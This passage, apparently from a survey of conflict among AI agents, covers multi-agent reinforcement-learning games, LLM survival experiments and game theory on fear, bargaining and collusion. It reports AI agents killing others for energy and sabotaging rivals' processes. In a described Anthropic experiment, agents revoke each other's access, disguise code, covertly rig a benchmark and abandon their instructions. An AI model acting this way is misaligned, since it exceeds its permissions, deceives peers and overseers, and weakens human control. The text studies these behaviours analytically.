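In the Gathering game, two agents walk around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other from the game for a set time. Hits don't change either agent's score, so the only reason to shoot is to get the apples the rival would have taken. Shooting therefore counts as conflict by the two tests in the opening section.

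After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when hits kept a rival out for longer. Both effects fit the calculation above. Leibo and colleagues call the length of the absence the "conflict cost". A longer absence also makes winning more valuable, because the attacker has the apples to itself while its rival is away, so it doesn't simply deter fighting as *F* does in the hawk-dove game.

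Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents from harsh settings with peaceful agents from plentiful ones and recorded the scores to find out which game the agents were playing. When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma rather than hawk-dove. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had no such time. In hawk-dove, an agent that gives way is safe, but in Gathering its rival can keep shooting it. An agent in Gathering might also shoot first because it expects an attack, a motive separate from scarcity.

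In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and cannot attack each other. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The selfish choice is to hunt alone. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when a partner could be further away and still count as nearby.

Larger networks made agents shoot more in Gathering but hunt alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both effects to larger networks being better able to learn the harder skill in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. On this evidence, more capable learners aren't more hostile in general.

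The peaceful agents in Gathering did little that depended on their rival, so by the definitions used here, their relation was closer to indifference than to cooperation. Leibo and colleagues call it cooperation and suggest that it may be the "default" in such situations because it is easier to learn.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards shot more, except when apples were very plentiful. Shooting takes time now but brings extra apples later, so these agents had more reason to do it. Agents that stored more past experience for training shot less, apparently because the extra experience helped them learn to dodge more than it helped them learn to aim.

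These experiments are important mainly as history. Each had only two agents, and a standard network had two layers of 32 units. The agents explored by choosing actions at random, so each tried the beam many times and learned what it did. An LLM agent has usually been trained on text about fighting before the game, and may never try fighting in it.

### Guarding part of a commons

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Julien Perolat and colleagues (2017) gave a larger group of learning agents a supply of apples that they could wipe out. An apple grew back only if others remained nearby, and it grew back faster when there were more of them. As the agents got better at collecting, they picked all the apples. Later in training, they learned to use a beam that temporarily removed rivals. With fewer agents active at once, the apples lasted longer.

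On some maps, walls left only a narrow way into a patch of apples. Agents there learned to keep others out, and an agent with a patch to itself could leave enough apples for regrowth. Attacking intruders therefore protected the apples from the overuse that peaceful agents had caused, but it also made the agents' rewards less equal. This resembles ownership, except that no rule barred other agents from the patch, so the holder had to keep defending it.

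Later environments changed what an agent loses by attacking. In Cleanup, agents must clear waste from a river before apples will grow. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) describes a version in which firing a penalty beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, which also leaves the game for 25 steps. Shooting there is more a way to punish an agent that won't clean than a way to get apples.

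Gallego also ran Gathering with ten agents, but had language models write the agents' program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a first version and revised it three times. The instruction was always to maximise the agents' average score. In one condition, the models received only that score after each version. In the other, they also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

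Of the programs that Gallego reproduces, one written with the score alone divided the map into vertical strips but also had several combat routines, including one for chasing a rival that had already been hit. Another, written with the extra measures, assigned each part of the map to the agent that could reach it first and never fired the beam. The apples and the available actions were the same in both conditions.

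Scarcity gave the models no good reason to write combat code, because all ten agents ran the same program and the aim was a high average score. Removing another agent and taking its apples did not raise the average, and any time spent aiming was wasted. The idea more likely came from the prompt, which described the beam as a way to remove rivals and supplied functions for targeting them, along with one called "exploitative_action". The extra measures also contained a hint, since they defined peace as the absence of aggressive beaming.

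The peaceful program also assigns ownership without messages. Every agent could see the whole map and compute the same borders, so no two claimed the same territory.

### Language-model agents that can attack

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts LLM agents in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. Moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1. The prompt tells agents that they die if they run out of energy, but it doesn't tell them to survive. It also says they can share energy, send messages, and "attack and kill" a nearby agent to take its energy.

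In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent could last about 20 steps longer by killing the other.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With a sentence calling it a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

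Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. The added sentence was "You are a player in a simulation game."

Masumori and Ikegami don't say how many trials they ran, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which fits six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the first prompt and one of six with the second. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. The results don't support their claim that aggression emerges only in larger models, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

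Communication didn't prevent the attacks. Before one attack, an agent noted that its neighbour hadn't answered an earlier message and reasoned that attacking might be the only way to survive. It then wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." This is only one example, and the study had no comparison test without messages.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) told five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, that survival was their primary motivation. The models spent energy on every token they generated and earned it by answering exam questions. They could recommend actions to one another before each round. In one variant, an agent could also spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a question, so that nobody earned anything for answering it.

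Over five runs of up to 30 rounds, the agents used sabotage four times. All four cases came from one model, Qwen3-8B, when it was told to maximise its own energy. No agent used sabotage when told to maximise the group's total.

This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because sabotage did little for the agent that used it. It brought the saboteur no energy and used up a turn in which the agent could have earned up to 800 units. There were 12 questions for five agents, so the spoiled question might have been one that no agent wanted. Hansen and colleagues tested scarcity separately by cutting the number of questions to six, but agents couldn't commit sabotage in that variant. The study therefore can't show whether scarcity makes sabotage more likely.

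The agents did find an easier way to hinder one another. Agents that answer the same question correctly have to split the reward, and when agents worked for themselves, they more often recommended the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves. Hansen and colleagues treat this as a sign of self-serving communication, though following such advice can sometimes be rational for the recipients.

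In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that couldn't communicate at all. In their OpenHarvest game, five agents share an orchard where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, as in Perolat and colleagues' game. Each agent can fire a beam that sends a rival back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. The prompt tells each agent that only its own points count, and doesn't mention survival.

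Every team ran out of apples, but teams of five Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept the orchard productive longest. They averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for six other models. When Opus played alongside four other models, its advantage disappeared, because the others ate what it left to regrow.

Guo and colleagues don't report how often agents fired at one another, but two records show that some did. In one, an agent running on GPT-6 Sol made shooting a rival its second goal of the game and completed it by step 10. Food was still plentiful at about that time, with apples on at least 10 of the 13 trees the agent had seen in its patch, though it may have expected a shortage. By step 40, rivals had sent it back to a starting point three times.

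The other record is an Opus agent's note about the rival it blamed most for stripping the trees: "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." By the calculation at the start of this section, freezing one of four rivals for 12 steps gains an agent more apples only if the attack takes fewer than three steps. Guarding the orchard would be harder still, because keeping all four rivals frozen would mean hitting one about every three steps, and the beam needs time to recharge.

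### Whether scarcity or the prompt causes the attacks

Scarcity may make agents hostile in these experiments, or the agents may attack because the experimenter lists an attack among their options and describes a situation that seems to call for it.

| Experiment | Messages | Attack available | Survival in the prompt | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, 2017 | No | Remove a rival for a time | No prompt | More when apples were scarce |
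| Sugarscape-style test | Yes | Kill a neighbour and take its energy | Death without energy, but no goal to survive | 0% to 83% of trials |
| Energy Society | Yes | Spoil a question, in one variant | Primary motivation | Four in all |
| OpenHarvest | No | Freeze a rival for 12 steps | Not mentioned | Some, but no rate reported |

Gathering provides the best support for the first reading. The agents had the same actions available throughout and no prompt to influence them, and they shot more often when apples grew back more slowly. This shows that scarcity can lead agents that learn from rewards to attack, provided they have a weapon and using it increases their reward.

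None of the LLM studies includes an equivalent test, one that varies scarcity while agents can attack and reports how the attack rate changes. Masumori and Ikegami describe attack rates above 80% "under extreme scarcity" in a two-agent test, but they didn't run a version with food. Their larger simulation did have food, and GPT-4o agents in it attacked occasionally and often shared. But it also had many more agents and ran for much longer, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity.

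Scarcity wasn't enough to make most LLM agents attack. Five of the eight models in the two-agent test never did, even with no food. Whether agents attacked depended heavily on the model and, for GPT-4o, apparently also on one sentence in the prompt.

Interpretations of that sentence's effect differ. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when it thought it was playing a game, so its earlier aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. The model may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story about starvation, and the new sentence suggested a different kind. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in the human writing the models trained on. Attack rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Under either one, this test is a risky basis for predicting how the same model would behave on a server.

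The second reading is also incomplete. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate", so the violent wording doesn't explain the attacks. Listing the option wasn't enough to cause them either, since the other five models didn't attack. But the reply form also had a line for naming a target at every step, which may have kept reminding the agents that they could attack. No experiment here compared agents that had an attack on their list with agents that could attack but had to think of it themselves.

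That comparison would be closer to the shared server. Nobody has told the index agent that it may attack the invoice agent, but its administrator rights let it stop any process. It might never consider an attack, in which case experiments that list one as an option overestimate the danger. It might instead find an attack that takes less effort and gains it more than the ones experimenters offered, and the four acts of sabotage in the Energy Society would then poorly predict its behavior.

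## Fights that start from suspicion

In the fights over apples and energy, an attacker could gain by removing its rival. Two agents can also fight when both would rather not. If the index agent believes that the invoice agent is about to shut it down, it may attack first to protect its own job. The invoice agent may reason the same way, even though neither would attack if it were sure it was safe from the other.

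### The reciprocal fear of attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides could end up fighting for this reason. He was thinking of nuclear war, but the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder may fear that, which gives him a reason to shoot, which gives the burglar a stronger reason, and so on. Business partners who could each run off with the joint money face the same problem.

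Schelling suspected that a small temptation to strike first, too weak to cause an attack by itself, might grow through this chain of fears. His first formal model does not behave that way. Each player gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A lone attacker gets 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5. Each player also has some known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through a mistake or irrationality. If that probability is *q* for the other player, then

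holding back: (1 − *q*) − 0.5 × *q*

attacking: 0.5 × (1 − *q*)

Holding back is better as long as *q* is below one half, so fear either has no effect or makes both players attack. When both probabilities are 20%, the players hold back and their fear adds nothing to the original risk. When either is above 50%, both attack for certain.

The result is less reassuring for long encounters. If the players move in turn, each has to consider the chance that the other will attack by mistake on any of its remaining turns. A 5% chance per turn adds up to 51% over 14 turns, so with these payoffs a player that expects 14 more turns should attack immediately. By this reasoning, two jobs that share a server all night are in more danger than two that share it for a few minutes.

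Schelling also found that a player can gain by weakening itself. If the index agent visibly gives up its ability to launch a surprise attack, the invoice agent has less reason to strike first, and both are safer. He compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) studied a slower version of the problem, in which states arm themselves because no authority above them can keep the peace. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. They arm in response, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its fears. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that states can end up at war this way even when their goals are compatible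 and they want only security.

On the server, the index agent might write a script that stops any process touching its folder, purely to protect the folder. But if the invoice agent's work passes through that folder, the script stops its process without explanation, and the invoice agent may write a similar script.

Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when others can tell the two apart. The index agent could meet both conditions by keeping a backup of its index, which would make an attack less damaging and give the invoice agent no reason to see a threat. The script doesn't meet the second condition because it looks the same as sabotage from outside.

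Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that rational agents may fall into this trap even if they understand it perfectly, when each is unsure how much the other would like to attack. Jervis described the trap using the stag hunt, in which both sides do best if both hold back. If they know that this is the game, they should be able to agree on restraint, and Baliga and Sjöström point out that Jervis thought the spiral happens partly because the people in it don't understand it.

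### How a 5% risk becomes a certainty

Baliga and Sjöström's model concerns two countries that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. The same reasoning works for two agents on a server, with payoffs made up for illustration. Each agent can hold back or attack, and it gets the following:

| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 3 + *b* | 1 + *b* |

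The bonus *b* is whatever the agent gains from the attack itself, such as a tidier disk. Each agent knows its own bonus but not the other's. If *p* is the probability that the other attacks, the averages are

holding back: 4 × (1 − *p*)

attacking: (3 + *b*) × (1 − *p*) + (1 + *b*) × *p* = 3 + *b* − 2*p*

so an agent holds back only if *b* is at most 1 − 2*p*.

Suppose both agents know that each bonus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.05. Only about 5% of agents (0.05/1.05) have a bonus above 1, and these attack even if they are certain that the other will hold back. But an agent that expects a 5% chance of attack will hold back only if its bonus is at most 0.90, and 14% of agents have a higher one. Both agents can work this out, so each should expect at least a 14% chance of attack, and the calculation repeats with 14% in place of 5%.

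| Expected chance of attack | Highest bonus at which an agent holds back | Share of agents that attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 14% |
| 14% | 0.72 | 31% |
| 31% | 0.38 | 64% |
| 64% | None | 100% |

These steps all happen in the agents' reasoning, before either has acted, and take no time on the server. By the last step, even an agent without a bonus chooses to attack, and gets 1 instead of 4. In 91% of pairs, neither agent has a bonus above 1, so neither would have attacked a neighbour it trusted.

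This result requires both the few committed attackers and the wide spread of bonuses below 1. If the highest possible bonus were 1 instead of 1.05, no agent would attack without being afraid, and everyone holding back would be an equilibrium. The spread matters because at every step it supplies more agents that need only slightly more fear to attack. Suppose that 5% of agents still have a bonus above 1 but everyone knows that the other 95% have no bonus. An agent without a bonus holds back unless it expects at least a 50% chance of being attacked. It expects only a 5% chance, so the fear doesn't spread.

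Baliga and Sjöström state the general requirement in terms of the cost of arming, *c*, which differs between players and which each player keeps private. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a player's cost is at most *c*, and let *d* be the loss from being unarmed when the other side arms. They call the requirement the multiplier condition:

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c*, for every possible *c*

The left side is the expected loss from staying unarmed for a player whose cost is *c*, if that player expects everyone more eager than itself to arm. The condition means that this loss is always at least as large as the cost of arming. When it holds, both sides are certain to arm, however few players would have armed unprovoked. It holds if all costs between zero and a maximum below *d* are equally likely, but fails if eager players are rare enough.

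The spiral also requires distrust on both sides. Suppose both agents know that the invoice agent's bonus is 0.5. The invoice agent will hold back if it thinks the chance of attack is at most 25%. The index agent would attack unprovoked only 5% of the time, so the invoice agent can hold back. The index agent knows this, so it has no reason to attack out of fear. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

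The numbers also support Jervis's point about defence. If a backup lets an agent that is attacked while holding back keep 1.5 points instead of losing everything, the share of agents that attack settles at about 9%. If the backup saves 2 points, no agents attack out of fear, and only the original 5% attack.

This spiral reaches certainty in five steps of reasoning, while the electronic mail game can involve dozens. An agent that takes only two steps attacks just 14% of the time, so the outcome for LLM agents would depend on how far ahead they reason and how far they think their neighbours do. It would also depend on what they believe about the neighbour's bonus, since agents on a real server have no agreed range to reason from.

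### How talk can stop the spiral

Baliga and Sjöström then add cheap talk by letting each player announce something before choosing whether to arm. Every player wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and Aumann doubted that promises could carry any information in this situation. For this reason, the obvious code, in which eager players are supposed to say "hawk" and reluctant ones "dove", fails. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both sides still arm with certainty under this code.

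In a stranger code that works, the players most eager to arm say "dove" and then arm anyway. The most reluctant also say "dove", and they mean it. Players in between say "hawk". If both players say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the reluctant players stay unarmed and risk that the other was lying.

Each kind of player has a reason to follow this code. The players most eager to arm say "dove" because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed victim. The most reluctant also say "dove", because saying "hawk" would draw them into more arms races. Players in between most want to match the other side, because they would hate to be the only one unarmed but gain little from being the only one armed. They say "hawk" because, although it makes the other side more likely to arm, it removes all doubt about what the other side will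 do.

Numbers show how well this works. Suppose that costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that being the only one unarmed loses 2 and that being the only one armed gains 0.01, less the cost of arming. Then 1% of players would arm unprovoked, and without talk everyone arms. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for this case gives the following:

| Cost of arming | Share of players | Message | Behaviour |
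|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | 7% | "Dove" | Arms against a "dove" |
| 0.07 to 0.19 | 11% | "Hawk" | Stays unarmed only against another "hawk" |
| Above 0.19 | 81% | "Dove" | Stays unarmed only against another "dove" |

Both players now stay unarmed in 68% of meetings. In 12%, one arms against a trusting opponent, and in the rest both arm.

Baliga and Sjöström's theorem is that the chance of conflict falls almost to zero as the gain from being the only one armed becomes very small. This is a strong requirement. In this example, raising the share of peaceful meetings from 68% to 96% means cutting the gain from 0.01 to 0.0001, which leaves one player in 10,000 that would arm unprovoked. The server example is far from meeting the requirement, because an attack there is worth 2 points more against a neighbour that holds back than against one that fights. An attacker therefore has a strong reason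 to pretend to be peaceful.

Talk can also fail where the theorem does apply. If players ignore all messages, everyone arms as before. In another equilibrium, players use the same code but draw the lines between the groups elsewhere, and peace prevails only about half the time. Two agents from different firms would have to arrive at the better equilibrium, including its rule that two threats mean peace, without having discussed it.

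### Bargains that both sides would prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that accounts of war based on fear are incomplete because they don't explain what stops the two sides from reaching an agreement. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would be better off agreeing in advance to the result they expect the fight to have. Agents with no channel can't do this because neither can make an offer. Fearon's argument suggests that opening a channel might not be enough, because something else could still prevent an agreement.

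In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Instead of agreeing, either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, minus $20). Any division that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so one side's share can be anywhere between $30 and $70. More generally, if A wins with probability *p*, and *c*_A and *c*_B are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, both prefer a deal that gives A a share between

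*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B

This range always exists if the prize is divisible, neither side is risk-seeking and both agree on *p*. But its width depends on what fighting costs. If stopping a rival's process costs each agent the equivalent of $1, the range shrinks to between $49 and $51, and a small disagreement about who would win is enough to eliminate it.

Disagreement about who would win can eliminate even a wide range of deals that both sides would otherwise prefer to fighting. If both sides in the original example are sure that they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argues that rational sides with the same information would agree on the odds, so such a disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has reasons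 to exaggerate or hide its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50%. Japan knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't just tell Russia, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it.

Two sides that agree on the odds can still fight if one doesn't know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose A can make one final demand, and fighting would cost B either $20 or $5. B would accept $30 in the first case but needs $45 in the second. A can demand $55, which B will accept either way. If A demands $70, B accepts when its cost is $20 and fights when its cost is $5, which leaves A with an average of $30. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's cost is $20, demanding $70 earns it $58 on average. That is more than $55, so A does better by taking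 a 30% risk of a fight that both would regret. B can't remove the risk by announcing that its cost is $5, because it would announce the same thing if its cost were $20.

A signal can be more believable if it requires a sacrifice that a bluffing side may be unwilling to make. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops. But such signals often work because they make war more likely, so they can increase the danger they are supposed to remove.

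Fearon's other main explanation is that a deal may exist but one side would later break it. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to this commitment problem, including those in which striking first is an advantage. If whichever side attacks first in the $100 example has an 80% chance of winning, attacking first is worth $60 to either side, and no division gives both of them $60. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight, but neither can rely on the other's promise not to attack first.

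Powell applies the same reasoning to disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Administrator rights on a server are one example. The two agents might agree that the index agent will have sole control until two o'clock and then hand it over. But once the index agent has sole control, the invoice agent can't make it do so.

Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, an example Fearon mentions. He doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because the sides could pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting. Powell also finds that deals better than fighting exist for indivisible prizes. But a lottery settles the matter only if the loser accepts the result.

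Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies these explanations to advanced AI systems. Such systems might be able to solve problems that states can't, for example by letting others inspect the code that determines how they will act. That would make their promises easier to believe, and their threats too. Hammond and colleagues also list unequal information and problems of commitment and trust as risk factors for groups of AI agents. Two firms that rent the same server are unlikely to let each other inspect their agents, so the agents would face both problems much as states do.

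### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic tested how current LLM agents behave when their instructions are incompatible and they find one another in the way. It gave three copies of the same Claude model their own virtual machines and told them to port the same Python backend, on a fourth machine, with a different target language for each. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours per episode and ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

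With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals' work, and the sabotage grew more aggressive. Agents removed one another's access, ran programs that kept stopping rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. This behavior meets both tests for conflict in the opening section.

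The suspicion behind the dispute was mistaken, because each agent was only following its instructions. But correcting the mistake would not have ended the dispute, because the backend could move to only one of the three languages. An agent that cared only about finishing its own migration would have had a reason to attack even a neighbour it trusted, like an agent with a bonus above 1.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agents accepted one. Some episodes were still unsettled after four hours. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours.

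The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then undid what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that these models, which often locked the others out before looking for a solution, are not strictly better at resolving such conflicts. A more capable agent can do more damage before it reconsiders. One Mythos Preview agent noted in its reasoning that revoking the others' access could harm "real colleagues", and weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

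The agents had no forum in this experiment, but they could all write to the project they were fighting over. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, they left notes there, in text files or in the short messages that accompany code changes. In them, the agents apologised for the sabotage, explained that they had received conflicting instructions and proposed a way to stop. They also removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

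By Fearon's reasoning, an apology alone should be weak evidence, since an agent that wanted its rivals to lower their guard would write the same one. Removing the harmful code is better evidence, because the others can check that it is gone and the agent gives something up by removing it. The explanation was also easy to believe. An agent told to use Rust that keeps finding TypeScript in its place can see that conflicting instructions would explain everything that has happened.

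In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament, agreeing to compare how fast the application ran in each language and keep the winner. This resembles the lottery that Fearon suggests for a prize that can't be divided, except that the agents could influence the odds. In its reasoning, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and it took care to hide that it was doing so. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result, although nothing forced them to.

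That peace meant the losing agents abandoned their instructions because of a contest that the agents had invented. Whoever wanted the Go version might have had good reasons unrelated to speed. Anthropic treats the outcome as an example of agents gaining autonomy in a way that weakens human oversight.

Anthropic attributes successful truces to a model considering what the others know and want, and to its having the judgement to stop and defer to a person when its instructions turn out to be ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do the first. Both explanations fit the episodes, but the experiment didn't vary either factor separately.

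These rates don't estimate how often agents fight in ordinary use. In every episode, Anthropic gave the agents goals that couldn't all be met and permissions broad enough to shut one another out. Most agents that meet by accident will have compatible tasks, and many will lack the permissions to do one another much harm. The experiment does show that agents can attack one another without being explicitly invited to. Anthropic describes the prompts as migration tasks, and the agents found their own methods, whereas in the survival games the experimenters listed an attack among the options.

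The truce rate may not hold in groups that mix models either. All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, so an agent ready to apologise was probably dealing with two others that were close to doing the same. A Mythos 5 agent that removed its defences next to two Opus 4.6 agents might have been locked out. Anthropic also didn't test agents that couldn't leave notes for one another, so it is unclear how many of the truces depended on the notes.

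## Cooperation and collusion through repeated play

The notes that agents left in the disputed backend were one way to make peace. Agents that meet repeatedly have another way, because each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose the index agent and the invoice agent play the quota game every hour instead of once, and each can see in the service's log whether the other held back or flooded. Neither can promise anything, but if one floods now, the other may stop holding back in later hours.

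### Grim trigger

The simplest strategy of this kind is grim trigger, in which an agent holds back until the other floods once, then floods in every later round. Game theorists write *T* for the payoff from flooding alone, *R* for mutual restraint, *P* for mutual flooding and *S* for holding back alone. In the quota game these are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Let *δ* be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the current one. It reflects both the agent's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that cares equally about both rounds but sees a 10% chance that the other agent's job will end before the next one has a *δ* of 0.9.

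When both agents follow grim trigger, an agent that keeps holding back gets *R* in every round, which is worth

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*)

An agent that floods gets *T* once and *P* from then on:

*T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*)

Holding back is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the quota game's payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, holding back is worth 30, while flooding is worth 14. At 0.4, holding back is worth 5, while flooding is worth about 5.7. The threat is believable because once both agents are flooding, neither gains by stopping alone.

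The argument works only if the agents don't know which hour is the last. If both know it is the tenth, nothing deters them from flooding in that hour. Restraint in the ninth hour then can't earn restraint in the tenth, so both flood in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier hour.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

Permanent restraint and permanent flooding are both equilibria of the repeated game. If each agent expects the other to flood forever, neither has a reason to hold back. More generally, by the folk theorem, if agents give enough weight to the future, any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the quota game, that guaranteed payoff is 1, which an agent can get by flooding.

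Suppose A floods every second hour, B always holds back, and any departure from this schedule sets off permanent flooding. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B is badly treated, but 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get from permanent flooding, and neither agent gains by breaking the schedule if both have a *δ* of at least 0.85. The same game therefore allows fair cooperation, exploitation and permanent flooding. The theorem doesn't predict which will occur, so it can't support a claim that cooperation is the default.

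Something other than the payoffs has to determine which equilibrium agents reach, as in one-shot games where agents must match each other. Agents running on the same model may reach the same equilibrium more easily, but it isn't necessarily a good one. Anthropic found that its agents, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

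### When agents misread each other

Occasional errors in the log are enough to make grim trigger fail. If each agent misreads the other's action 1% of the time, the first false alarm comes after about 50 rounds on average, and both agents then flood permanently.

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. An agent that follows it holds back in the first round and then copies the other's last action. Suppose both agents follow it and A mistakes B's restraint for flooding. A floods in the next round while B holds back. In the round after that, each copies the other, so B floods and A holds back. They keep taking turns flooding until one of them misreads the other again. That second error is equally likely to restore restraint or to leave both flooding, and mutual flooding also lasts until there is another error.

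In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four cells of the payoff table. Each agent therefore averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

instead of 3. More accurate reading delays this drift but doesn't change where it leads. With a 0.1% error rate, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds, so two agents that share a service for one night would probably never notice the problem.

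An agent can avoid the drift by sometimes ignoring a flood. If both agents ignore 30% of floods, they average 2.98 even with a 1% error rate. But an agent that ignores too many floods gives the other a reason to flood. Flooding once gains an agent 2 points, and it then loses 3 if the other retaliates for one round. An agent that values both rounds equally has no reason to flood if the other retaliates at least two thirds of the time, so the other can safely ignore up to a third of floods.

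### Price wars that nobody started

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels in which firms can't see how much the others sell but can all see the market price. A low price may mean that one firm sold more than its share or that demand was weak.

The firms in this model keep their output low as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When the price falls below that level, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time and then resume cooperating. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know it. They still have to raise output, because a firm that expected its rivals to excuse a low price would produce more.

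The same reasoning applies to the quota game if the agents can see only whether the service was slow in the last hour. Suppose that it is slow 60% of the time when one agent floods. When both hold back, outside traffic still slows it with some probability *q*. After a slow hour, both agents flood for *N* hours and then start again. With these payoffs, neither gains by cheating if

1 − *δ* ≤ *δ* × (1 − *δ*^*N*) × (0.6 − 2*q*)

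For a *δ* of 0.95, this gives:

| Slow hours when both hold back | Shortest flooding that deters cheating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 hours | 3 |
| 10% | 3 hours | 2.54 |
| 20% | 6 hours | 1.91 |
| 25% | 15 hours | 1.42 |
| 30% or more | No length works | 1 |

As false alarms become more common, future cooperation is worth less, so an agent has less to lose by cheating. Punishments then have to last longer to deter cheating, which lowers the value of cooperation further. Once outside traffic slows the service half as often as a cheat would, even permanent flooding doesn't deter cheating.

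*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested this theory in an experiment. Monitoring was a key factor in collusion, as Green and Porter's model implies. But the participants' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones, so they acted more as if they were following grim trigger.

Cooperation is harder still when each agent has a private signal. Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they all know when a price war has begun. Suppose instead that the two agents reach the service by different routes, and only the index agent has a slow hour. If it believes that the invoice agent has been holding back, it should attribute the slow hour to outside traffic and expect the invoice agent, which noticed nothing, to keep holding back. Flooding would then start an unnecessary fight, so the index agent prefers to let the slow hour pass. But if both agents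 always reason this way, neither punishes flooding. Like the players in the electronic mail game, they lack common knowledge, here about whether punishment is due. Cooperative equilibria exist in some games of this kind, but they rely on more delicate strategies.

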